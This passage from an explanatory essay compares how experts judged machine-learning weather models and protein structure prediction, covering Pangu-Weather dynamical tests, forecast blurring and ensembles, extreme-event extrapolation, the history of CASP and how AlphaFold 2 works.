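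Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, looked for false links in Pangu-Weather. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled this out. To isolate the effect of a disturbance, they first made the average weather for the season stand still:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big(N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big) + f$$

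$N$ is Pangu-Weather, $x_t$ is the present state and $\bar{x}$ is the seasonal average. The term in brackets is the change Pangu-Weather would make to the average state in one step, and subtracting it cancels that change. The term $f$ is a steady push, such as constant heating, and is zero in three of the four tests. If the atmosphere starts at $\bar{x}$ with no push, it stays there, so any later change must come from what the experimenters add.

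| What Hakim and Masanam added | What Pangu-Weather predicted |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 degrees a day in the tropics around Indonesia | A chain of highs and lows spread into both hemispheres over 20 days and was stronger in the winter one |
| A dip in the winter jet stream east of Japan | A surface storm formed east of the dip within two days, and smaller storms followed behind it |
| A 100-metre dip in the 500 hPa surface, with no matching wind | Air flowed towards the dip, then turned until it blew around it |
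| A low-pressure area in the tropical Atlantic in late summer | Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones became hurricanes |

The third test is the most informative because real weather outside the tropics hardly ever looks like the test's starting state. Air begins to flow into a low from all sides, but the Earth's rotation deflects it to the right in the northern hemisphere until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise throughout. After six hours it blew almost parallel to the contours, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres. The timing was about right for that latitude. Hakim and Masanam used separately trained networks for the one-, three- and six-hour forecasts, yet the forecasts formed a coherent sequence.

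They also repeated the hurricane test with no moisture in the air, and the storm, which had intensified rapidly in the first test, decayed. Pangu-Weather has no formula for the heat that condensing water releases, but it had learned that hurricanes need moisture.

These results are hard to explain if the network only retrieves similar past maps. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because Hakim and Masanam compared the predictions with textbook behaviour and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. Their method also cancels any drift in the average state, so it could not test Dueben's concern about long runs.

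### Weak winds and weak storms

In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), Bonavita, a scientist at ECMWF, examined ordinary forecasts from the same model, Pangu-Weather, and reached a less favourable conclusion. Outside the tropics, most of the wind blows along the pressure contours, but a small part crosses them. That part makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, this part was too weak, even relative to the rest of the wind, and it weakened further as the forecast went on.

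Pangu-Weather does not predict vertical motion, so Bonavita calculated it from the horizontal winds. Over the oceans, this motion was about 40 percent weaker than in physics-based forecasts made with ERA5's version of the IFS, and about half as strong as in the operational IFS. These figures cover only a few days in September 2023. He also found that Pangu-Weather's maps lost detail at scales below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are at most 28 km apart.

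Bonavita's findings are compatible with those of Hakim and Masanam. Pangu-Weather can get the wind direction and a storm's location right while making the associated rising air much too weak. Bonavita concluded that it was a tool for minimising certain forecast errors, similar in purpose to post-processing, rather than a general simulator of the atmosphere. That may be enough for someone who needs next week's temperature, but not for a forecaster who works out where it will rain from the pattern of rising air.

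He also suspected that smoothness accounted for some of Pangu-Weather's good scores, but he could not tell how much. GraphCast still scored better than ECMWF's forecasts after Lam and colleagues blurred both, so smoothness was not the main reason for its lead.

Contrary to the skeptics' doubts, networks without conservation laws have forecast accurately up to ten days ahead. Drift has not been a serious problem over a few days either. In Selz's three-day runs, Pangu-Weather lost much of its fine detail on the first day and very little after that. But the skeptics were right that a network can score well and still produce physically inconsistent winds.

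### Keeping some of the equations

Hybrid models solve some physical equations and use machine learning for the rest. In NeuralGCM, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, a conventional solver calculates how air moves under gravity and the Earth's rotation. A neural network replaces the parameterizations, the partly empirical formulas for clouds, rain and other small-scale processes.

Researchers had trained networks to imitate parameterizations before, as in Dueben's example of wave drag, but usually separately from the solver. NeuralGCM's developers trained the network and the solver together on forecasts of up to five days. An error in the network's clouds therefore changes the winds, and training can correct the network for that effect. According to Selz and Craig, the training score also penalises excessive smoothing. The solver's drawback is that it becomes unstable with steps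 much longer than an hour, while GraphCast takes six-hour steps.

NeuralGCM did no better than the purely learned models in the butterfly test. On graphics processors it produced noise, and on ordinary processors it showed no fast growth at all. Tiny errors first grow rapidly in thunderstorms, which the network handles, so correct equations for the large-scale flow may not help. ICON also uses a parameterization for thunderstorms on its coarser grids, but people designed it from physical reasoning, and it does produce the fast growth.

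The equations may matter more for climate than for weather. Palmer called extrapolation the "Achilles Heel" of AI and thought AI methods failed completely at predicting a climate without precedent. NeuralGCM keeps the equations of motion, and its developers reported that it could follow the observed climate for decades when they supplied the sea temperatures. Still, they found that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. So far, Palmer's narrower claim about climate has held up better than his prediction for days 7 to 10.

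### Why forecasts blur and how ensembles help

Extreme weather poses two problems for a learned model. It may have to predict a familiar kind of storm whose exact path is uncertain, or an event stronger than any in its training data. Uncertainty about the path causes the blurring already seen in networks trained on squared error.

If $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $a$ the forecast, the expected squared error is

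$$E\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \text{var}(Y) + \big(E[Y]-a\big)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $a$ equals the average outcome. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 50 hPa at one of ten places, all equally likely. A forecaster who picks one place will usually make two errors, predicting a storm where there is none and missing the real one. The squared errors over the ten places total 4,500 on average. Predicting the average outcome, a drop of 5 hPa everywhere, halves this to 2,250, although no such weather can occur.

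Pangu-Weather's developers trained it to minimise absolute error instead, which favours the median outcome. At each of the ten places, the storm fails to arrive nine times out of ten, so the median outcome is no storm. Bonavita's example is Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS forecast 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so both forecasts were too weak, but Pangu-Weather's barely showed a typhoon.

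A network that produces an ensemble can avoid this if its training rewards a realistic range of outcomes. One suitable score is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, and $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread, which identical forecasts don't get. In the storm example, suppose a tenth of the ensemble's forecasts put the full 50 hPa storm at each place. The ensemble's average score per place is 4.5, where lower is better. Predicting no storm scores 5, and predicting a weak low everywhere scores 9. The ensemble now scores best, and each of its forecasts contains a full-strength storm.

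GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, instead starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, given the two most recent ones. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so repeated runs give an ensemble. Selz and Craig found that GenCast's winds kept a realistic amount of energy down to scales of about 300 km. Most of the other learned models began to lose energy at scales between 1,000 and 500 km.

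Ensembles have removed much of the blurring, which turned out to come more from the training score than from the missing physics. Forecasts of storm strength have improved too, as DeepMind showed with hurricanes in 2025, though extra training data on past hurricanes also helped.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Even a network that produces sharp forecasts may fail on weather more extreme than any in its training data. Schultz and colleagues noted that a decade of German training data would contain fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain at any one location. The earlier evidence they cited on how networks handle extremes was mixed.

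*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on all of the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both predicted everyday global weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

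The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms in only one ocean basin. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. A network may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if similar events have happened somewhere else. Hurricane Melissa, which DeepMind's model predicted well in 2025, does not show whether a network can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on, because the historical record already contained other Category 5 hurricanes.

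*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared ECMWF's HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model on real heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the training period. HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

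Studies that select events by their outcome can mislead, as Schultz and colleagues had warned in general terms. If researchers look only at days when a record fell, a model that always predicts records will seem excellent. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models predicted too few records overall, which such selection does not explain. Blurring could account for some of the result, since all the learned models tested make single forecasts. The deleted-storm experiment is better evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because the two versions of FourCastNet differed only in their training data.

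The doubt about unprecedented weather has held up best of the doubts about missing physics. Warnings matter most for such weather, and good average scores don't show that a model can forecast it. Physics-based models have trouble with it too, as Palmer's example of the Kerala floods shows, but their equations don't depend on whether similar weather has happened before.

### Forecasting directly from observations

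GraphCast and Pangu-Weather still need a physics-based system for their training data and starting states. Bonavita argued that further progress in learned models would therefore depend on the slower development of physics-based ones.

The dependence also limits what a network can learn. Palmer pointed out that forecasts tend to be poor when they start with large clusters of thunderstorms upwind. Instruments observe these clusters well, but a model with too coarse a grid can't represent them, so data assimilation distorts or discards much of the information, and more observations would not help much. He proposed a physics-based model with a grid of 1 to 3 km. Schultz and colleagues instead saw an opportunity for a network to take observations directly as input and use small-scale patterns that the conventional chain loses.

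*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, which takes this approach. One part of the system turns observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other sources into a global estimate of the current weather. A second part steps this estimate forward in time, and a third produces forecasts for individual stations. Its global forecasts beat an operational physics-based model for several quantities and lead times, and its station forecasts had skill up to ten days ahead. Once trained, it needs no physics-based model to make a forecast. But its developers trained it using ERA5, a record of past weather produced with a physics-based model, so physics still shaped what it learned.

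ECMWF's GraphDOP removes that dependence as well. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues described it in 2024 as a system that learns and starts its forecasts only from observations, with no analysis or reanalysis at any stage. It learns, for example, how satellite radiation measurements relate to temperatures recorded by balloons and stations, and how both change over time. Its developers reported skilful forecasts of some weather quantities up to five days ahead.

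Together, these systems show that a network can learn the whole forecasting chain, and can do so without any physics-based data. That answers part of the question Schultz and colleagues asked about replacing the chain. The harder part was whether such a network can replace most or all of the existing systems, and neither result shows that it can. GraphDOP's five-day forecasts don't show how well it would do on days 7 to 10, and having skill is a much lower standard than beating the IFS. A replacement would also have to provide reliable probabilities and warnings of extreme weather, two of the requirements on which Schultz and colleagues had based their doubts.

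## What protein scientists expected before 2020

Rasp and Thuerey doubted learned weather models partly because physics-based forecasts were already so good. Protein scientists did not have this reason for doubt, because physics had never been the best way to predict the shape of a large protein. By 2018 the leading groups relied mainly on evolutionary data and neural networks, and their doubts were about how soon these methods would become accurate enough. The scientist who made the most detailed forecast wrote in December 2018 that this might take four years if progress continued at its recent rate, but saw no real reason to assume that it would.

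### The energy function and the search

To predict a protein's structure from physics alone, scientists need a formula that scores protein shapes, called an energy function, and a way to search for the shape with the lowest score. The natural shape must have the lowest score, and the search must find it among all the others.

An energy function adds up thousands of small terms for the forces between atoms, the bending of chemical bonds and the effect of the surrounding water. A protein's natural shape usually has only slightly lower energy than the alternatives, so small errors matter. Suppose its true energy is 10 units lower than another shape's, and each of the two energies is calculated as a sum of 1,000 terms with independent random errors of about 0.3. Each sum is then off by about 9.5, and the function gives the other shape the lower energy nearly one time in four. A real protein has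 a vast number of alternative shapes, so a few are likely to score better than the natural one. A more thorough search doesn't fix this, because it finds more of these wrong shapes.

The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal drew attention to the size of the search in the 1960s. If each residue in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the number of possible shapes is

$$3^{100} \approx 5\times10^{47}$$

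A protein that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need about $1.6\times10^{27}$ years to try every possible shape. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* points out that this is far longer than the age of the universe, yet proteins often fold within seconds.

Levinthal's number, like Palmer's $10^{30}$ years for a weather analogue, comes from multiplying many independent possibilities, and both rule out only a blind search. In *Protein folding*, Rose calls Levinthal's paradox a back-of-the-envelope conundrum and credits Zwanzig and his co-authors with showing that a suitably biased search resolves it. Levinthal suggested that neighbouring parts of the chain form contacts quickly and guide the rest of the folding.

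Suppose the chain first folds in ten segments of ten residues each, one at a time. Each segment has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible shapes, so all ten take at most 590,490 tries. If the folded segments can fit together in another 59,049 ways, the total is about 650,000 tries, which would take less than a ten-millionth of a second. This example assumes that each segment can fold correctly without the others, which is only partly true of real proteins. *The protein folding problem* (2007) describes folding in a similar way, with local parts forming independently first and the global structure forming later.

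*Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, February 2020) treated the paradox as solved. But knowing that proteins have a shortcut was not enough for programmers to reproduce it, because a program following the same path still needed an accurate energy function to determine each step.

### What the hardness proofs left open

In the 1990s, computer scientists studied the search for a protein's lowest-energy fold using a much simplified protein called the HP model. Its chain lies on a grid, one residue per point, and each residue is either hydrophobic (H), meaning it avoids water, or polar (P). The energy falls by one unit for each pair of H residues that are adjacent on the grid but not along the chain. They proved that finding that fold is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in a time growing only as a fixed power of the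 chain's length would also solve thousands of other difficult problems quickly, and most experts believe no such method exists.

The NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case, so it holds even if the only hard sequences are ones that never occur in nature. Sudoku is also NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but people finish newspaper puzzles because setters choose ones that can be finished. Evolution has made a similar selection, since a protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* adds the physical argument that a chain moves along an energy landscape and visits only a tiny fraction of its possible shapes. Success in predicting the structures of natural proteins would not be evidence of a fast method for all such hard problems, though the article suggests that it might point to one.

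The hardness proofs make two other assumptions that need not hold in practice, so a scientist could accept every proof and still expect to predict most natural structures. The first is that the solver must find the exact energy minimum, although a biologist may be content with a shape that is an ångström or two off. The second is that the solver has only the sequence and the energy formula, whereas a real program can also use thousands of related proteins.

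### What physical simulation had achieved

Molecular dynamics is the most direct approach to the problem. A program calculates the force on every atom, advances the atoms' motion by about two femtoseconds ($2 \times 10^{-15}$ seconds) and repeats. Simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps.

In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research reported simulations of up to about a millisecond on Anton, a supercomputer they had built for the purpose. They simulated 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 residues, and most folded to shapes close to the measured ones. So for these proteins the energy function was good enough and the search was feasible. But the researchers had picked proteins that fold unusually fast. A protein that takes a second to fold needs a thousand times as many steps as one that takes a millisecond, and each step requires more computation for a longer chain. Simulation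 was therefore not a practical way to predict the structures biologists wanted.

Physics had a more practical role in refinement, where a program tries to improve an approximate model. CASP, the blind test of structure prediction, added a category for this in 2008. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, recall that one motive was a belief that "informatics based methods" were reaching their limits and that only a return to physics could produce models to rival experiment. They thought this had proved partly true. Three of the four best refinement methods in 2016 used molecular dynamics, but only one relied on it alone.

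Refinement was also unreliable. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that even the best groups improved only 60 to 70 percent of the starting models in each of the three rounds from 2014 to 2018. For 10 to 15 percent of the models, no group made a significant improvement. Some of these failures occurred because the programs left out neighbouring molecules that hold the real protein in shape.

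### CASP's flat decade

The best scores in free modelling, the category for proteins without a usable template, hardly rose in the ten years or so before CASP10 in 2012. In *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*, Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2013) detected no recent gain in free modelling and found that the overall backbone accuracy of the models had changed little since CASP5, a decade earlier.

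The flat line probably understates the progress, because the targets had become harder as experimentalists moved on to larger and more unusual proteins. The 2013 comparison also showed substantial improvement in the parts of a model that a single template doesn't cover. Still, the scores available in 2012 gave little reason to expect a sudden advance.

Most successful free-modelling programs of that time used fragment assembly. They changed the shape of a short section of the chain, kept changes that improved a score, and repeated this many thousands of times in each of many runs. The score came largely from statistics on solved structures, so these methods already depended on data as well as physics. Moult and colleagues write that fragment assembly could get the overall fold right for proteins shorter than 100 residues. Models with the right overall fold were almost unknown for longer proteins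 until 2016.

### Positions that mutate together

Progress eventually came from evolutionary data. Since the 1990s, researchers had tried to predict which amino acids are in contact from positions that mutate together in a multiple sequence alignment, but for many years only about 20 percent of their most confident predictions were right.

One reason was that correlations spread. If residue 1 touches residue 2, and residue 2 touches residue 3, then 1 and 3 tend to vary together even if they are far apart. Suppose each touching pair has a correlation of 0.8. Residues 1 and 3 then have a correlation of 0.64 without any contact. A partial correlation removes the part that passes through residue 2:

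$$r_{13\cdot2}=\frac{r_{13}-r_{12}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

Here it is zero, while the real contact between residues 1 and 2 still has a value of about 0.62 after the same correction for residue 3. The new statistical methods of the early 2010s applied a similar correction to all pairs at once. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider this the key advance behind the gains of 2014 and 2016.

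The next table gives the share of predicted contacts that were correct for the best group in each round. It counts only the most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein, and only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart along the chain.

| Round | Correct contacts | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10, 2012 | Little more than 20% | Continued a long period without much change |
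| CASP11, 2014 | 27% | The new statistics produced accurate large models for two targets |
| CASP12, 2016 | 47% | Most groups adopted the new statistics |
| CASP13, 2018 | 70% | Several groups used deep neural networks |

*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* puts the 2018 figure slightly higher, at 74.4 percent.

More accurate contact predictions led to more accurate structures. One free-modelling target in 2016 had an alignment of 5,095 sequences, and all of its most confidently predicted contacts were correct. The best model scored 80 on GDT_TS, CASP's accuracy scale from 0 to 100, while 20 automated servers averaged 39. In the same round, half of the 32 targets longer than 100 residues had a model that scored above 50, roughly the level at which the overall fold is right.

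Neural networks made further use of the alignments by treating the table of residue pairs as an image. Each pixel stands for one pair, and the network learns from solved structures to predict which pairs are in contact. It can use the surrounding pixels as well as the pair's own signal, and it needs fewer related sequences than the statistical methods did. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) date the first use of deep learning for this purpose at CASP to 2012 in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*. Their own system came third out of 98 in 2018. Protein scientists had therefore seen six years of blind tests involving deep learning by the time DeepMind entered, while weather scientists in 2018 had seen only a few small experiments.

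### AlphaFold at CASP13

DeepMind first took part in CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, now often called AlphaFold 1 to distinguish it from its successor. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked.

A network of 220 convolutional blocks took the protein's sequence and features of its alignment as input. For each pair of residues, it predicted the probability that the distance between them fell into each of 64 ranges. This contains much more information than a contact prediction, which classes residues 9 ångström apart and residues 20 ångström apart alike as "not in contact". A distance prediction separates the two cases and also indicates how certain the estimate is.

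The program then turned the probabilities into a score for any proposed shape:

$$V_{\text{distance}} = -\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[\log P\big(d_{ij}\mid S,\text{MSA}(S)\big)-\log P\big(d_{ij}\mid \text{length}\big)\Big]$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between residues $i$ and $j$ in the proposed shape, $S$ is the sequence and $\text{MSA}(S)$ is its alignment. The second probability comes from a smaller network that receives the protein's length but not its sequence. A lower score is better, and a distance lowers the score when it is more likely for this protein than for others of the same length. If the main network gives a distance a probability of 0.5 and the smaller one gives it 0.05, that pair lowers the score by the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. If the main network instead gives it 0.01, the pair raises the score by 1.6.

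Two more terms favoured likely angles along the chain and kept atoms from overlapping. The program started with angles that the network predicted were likely, then adjusted all of them in small steps that lowered the total score. It repeated this from many starting points and kept the shape with the lowest score.

This design avoids both old obstacles. The score needs to be right for only one family of proteins, so no one needs to write a formula that works for all of them. It is also smooth, so the program can move downhill to a good shape without trying huge numbers of alternatives. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered his own neural network, stressed that the score was not an energy in the usual sense. The physics it did contain contributed little. On 377 test proteins, the average TM-score, a measure of overall fit from 0 to 1, was about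 0.64. It fell to 0.27 when the distance term was removed but barely changed when the term that prevents overlaps was removed.

According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's team first tried fragment assembly and found halfway through CASP13 that simple gradient descent worked as well. He thought researchers were so used to feeding predicted contacts into a complicated folding program that most of the field, including DeepMind, had trouble seeing that this step was unnecessary.

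AlphaFold produced accurate models, with a TM-score of at least 0.7, for 24 of 43 free-modelling domains, and the next best group did so for 14. A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit. Twelve of the 43 were borderline cases with some resemblance to known structures. AlphaFold also did well on proteins with good templates, although it did not use templates.

AlQuraishi estimated that the best free-modelling score had risen about 1.8 times as much as in an average recent round. The second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had improved by almost exactly the usual amount. Zhang's program combined ordinary contact predictions with a sophisticated folding method, while another academic group, led by Jinbo Xu, predicted distances but used a simple folding method. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's distance predictions and Zhang's folding method together might have rivalled AlphaFold if the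 groups had shared their methods before each round ended.

### AlQuraishi's forecast

In December 2018, days after the CASP13 meeting, AlQuraishi projected that if progress continued at the new rate, the mean GDT_TS in free modelling might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. He wrote that one could then call the problem solved as far as the overall fold was concerned. But he saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs.

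His first reason was that biologists were not solving new protein structures at an increasing rate, whereas in many areas of machine learning the supply of training examples keeps growing faster. Waiting would therefore not help. This resembles the argument that the weather record was too short, and its weakness was visible at the time. AlphaFold learned from solved structures but also used related sequences, which genome sequencing was adding rapidly. Moult and colleagues expected contact prediction to become more useful for this reason. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that a large new source of sequences, DNA collected from whole environments such as soil or seawater, had made only a modest difference by 2018.

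He also thought people had left the meeting too optimistic. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to DeepMind's excellent engineering. A team like that joins a field only once, so the benefit of its engineering might not be repeated. The trend was also uncertain because it rested on only a few rounds after a decade with almost no progress, and the difficulty of the targets varied from one round to the next.

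AlQuraishi's assessment of progress also depended on the score used. On GDT_HA, the stricter version of GDT_TS, he saw a good trend, but predictions were still much further from a solution than on GDT_TS. For drug design, which needs an accuracy of about 1 ångström in the pocket where the drug binds, he could not tell whether there had been any progress.

Later in the same essay he was more hopeful. He estimated that predictions of the overall fold were already very good in perhaps 30 percent of cases and reasonably good in another 20 percent, and he called "something like a solution" conceivable within about five years. He said there were compelling reasons to argue either way about the trend, and that the solution might come mainly from better engineering. That last point fits poorly with his earlier remark that progress at this rate would need conceptual breakthroughs. In both passages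 he gave a conditional timescale of roughly 2022 to 2023, without a probability.

He was much more pessimistic about predicting a structure from a single sequence. Methods based on alignments predict the shape that a family of proteins shares, so they are less useful for a mutated protein or one designed from scratch. His own network was meant for this problem, but he saw no sign of real progress on it. He wrote that a solution could just as well be 20 years away.

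### Other expectations before CASP14

Some earlier statements had been optimistic. In 2007, *The protein folding problem* answered the question of when the problem would be solved by saying that structure prediction had become "quite good". In August 2008, *Science* ran an article titled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. CASP's free-modelling scores then stayed flat for several more years, which gave anyone making a forecast in 2018 a reason to be cautious.

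In October 2019, CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, called the prediction of the correct fold "essentially solved" for single proteins with at least a few dozen related sequences, but wrote that models were "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". They thought deep learning was likely to bring further progress at CASP14, in 2020, and hoped to see that progress in refinement and in predictions of how proteins fit together. They did not say when models might match experiments.

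DeepMind's researchers did not publish a date by which they expected to solve structure prediction either. Senior and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that free-modelling predictions "only rarely approach" experimental accuracy and that AlphaFold was starting to be accurate enough to provide biological insights. As late as November 2020, *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* grouped AlphaFold with a program called GALAXY as accurate, rapidly emerging newcomers.

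| Source and date | Expectation | Horizon | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | Mean GDT_TS of about 85 in free modelling | Two rounds, or four years | "Perhaps", if the trend continued |
| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | "Something like a solution" for overall folds | About five years | "Conceivable", if the trend continued |
| AlQuraishi, December 2018 | Structures from single sequences | Possibly 20 years | Very uncertain |
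| Kryshtafovych and colleagues, October 2019 | Further progress from deep learning | CASP14, in 2020 | "Likely" |
| Kryshtafovych and colleagues, October 2019 | Models as accurate as X-ray structures | None given | "Still a long way" off |
| Senior and colleagues, January 2020 | Further development of AlphaFold's methods | None given | A hope |

None of these scientists wrote anything as blunt as Palmer's "extremely unlikely". The closest is the belief, from around 2008, that methods based on data were reaching their limits, but Moult and colleagues described it only ten years later. Interviews and news reports from 2018 to 2020 may contain blunter doubts. Recollections from after CASP14 are weaker evidence, because people who know the outcome may misremember how unlikely it had seemed. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) calls the CASP14 organisers'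 announcement of a solution "surprising". That description was written in hindsight, but it fits what AlQuraishi had written in 2018.

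## How AlphaFold 2 overturned the expectations

In October 2019, CASP's organisers wrote that predicted protein models were still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures. At the CASP14 meeting, which began on 30 November 2020, they declared structure prediction solved for single protein chains. They based this on the results of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second entry, which had a median accuracy score (GDT_TS) of 92.4 out of 100.

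### How the network reads an alignment

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2 as a completely different model from the 2018 one. It takes a protein's sequence, a multiple sequence alignment of related proteins and, where available, the structures of a few similar proteins as templates, and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. Conventional search programs build the alignment from several databases, one of which covers about 2.2 billion protein sequences.

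With an alignment, the network avoids much of the search that a physics-based program faces, because the related sequences already indicate which residues touch.

Earlier programs reduced the alignment to a table showing how strongly each pair of positions varied together. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences and works with two arrays. The first has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the second has an entry for each pair of residues. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, updates both arrays repeatedly.

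In every block, the alignment updates the pairs. Slightly simplified, the rule is

$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}a_{si}\otimes b_{sj}\Big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ describes residues $i$ and $j$, and $N$ is the number of sequences. The network computes $a_{si}$ and $b_{sj}$ from sequence $s$ at the two positions, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in $a_{si}$ by every number in $b_{sj}$. The weights $W$ are set by training. Suppose the only feature were electric charge, +1 or −1. If residues 30 and 75 always carry opposite charges, the product is −1 in every sequence, and so is the average. If each charge is equally common and the two residues' charges are unrelated, the products average to about zero. In practice, the network learns which features to compare.

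The network also uses the pair array when it processes the alignment. Within each sequence, residues exchange information through attention, which gives some residues more weight than others. The pair array adjusts those weights, so an early estimate of which residues are close together affects what the network extracts from the sequences next.

The pair entries also update one another in groups of three. Any three residues form a triangle, and their distances must satisfy

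$$d_{ij}\le d_{ik}+d_{kj}$$

If residue 30 is 5 ångström from residue 50, and residue 50 is 6 ångström from residue 75, then residues 30 and 75 are at most 11 ångström apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates its representation of each pair of residues using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to, but it does not force the result to obey this distance limit. AlQuraishi (2021) writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that many researchers, including his own group, had tried to impose such rules mathematically, whereas DeepMind only made it easy for related pairs to share information.

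### Building the structure without an energy function

AlphaFold 1 predicted distances that could contradict one another, and a separate program then searched for the shape that best fitted them. In AlphaFold 2, a part of the network called the structure module produced the shape directly, so training could adjust every step from the alignment to the final coordinates together.

The module treats each residue as a rigid piece of backbone with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation. Over eight rounds, the module moves and turns them, then predicts the angles of the side chains. In each round, residues exchange information mainly with others nearby in space. This step, called invariant point attention, gives the same result however the whole protein is turned.

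The network can move the pieces without keeping them connected in a chain, which lets it improve all parts of the protein at once. In a connected chain, turning one bond by 10 degrees can move an atom 50 ångströms away by almost 9 ångströms, so correcting one part can ruin another.

During training, the computer scores the result by laying each predicted residue over the corresponding real one and measuring how far all the atoms are from their true positions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

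$$\text{FAPE}=\frac{1}{N_fN_a}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min\Big(c,\;\big\lVert R_k^{-1}(x_i-t_k)-R_k^{*-1}(x_i^{*}-t_k^{*})\big\rVert\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the position of atom $i$, $R_k$ and $t_k$ are the orientation and position of residue $k$, and stars mark the true values. $N_f$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of residues and atoms, and $c$ limits the penalty for very large errors. A score based only on distances could not reject a mirror image of the protein, because all the distances in a mirror image are correct. This score can.

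AlphaFold 2 predicts structures without a hand-written energy function. The network forms hydrogen bonds, for example, without a term that rewards them. Jumper and colleagues use a conventional formula for the forces between atoms only after the prediction, to remove impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms. This step does not improve the measured accuracy of the backbone.

The network may still have learned a rough substitute for an energy function. Jumper and colleagues suggest that it needs the alignment to find the approximate shape but relies on it much less to refine the details. In later experiments consistent with this idea, researchers gave the network candidate structures without an alignment and could use its confidence scores to separate real structures from false ones.

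### Recycling, confidence and training data

After the first pass, the whole network runs up to three more times, with its previous output as an additional input, a process DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the predicted structure changed along the way, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts until almost the last block.

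AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each residue on a scale from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. On 10,795 chains, the fitted relation between this estimate and the measured accuracy was

$$\text{accuracy}=0.997\times\text{pLDDT}-1.17$$

so an estimate of 90 corresponds to a measured score of about 89 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for some confident mistakes. An energy score can rank candidate shapes, but it does not by itself show how close the best one is to the truth. DeepMind also used the confidence estimates to choose among five separately trained versions of the network for each target.

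The estimates also helped with the shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank held only about 170,000 structures, many of them near-duplicates. DeepMind's team had a trained network predict the structures of about 356,000 other sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from experimental structures. The new network received shortened proteins and reduced alignments, which made the old predictions hard to copy and forced it to learn to reach a similar answer from less information.

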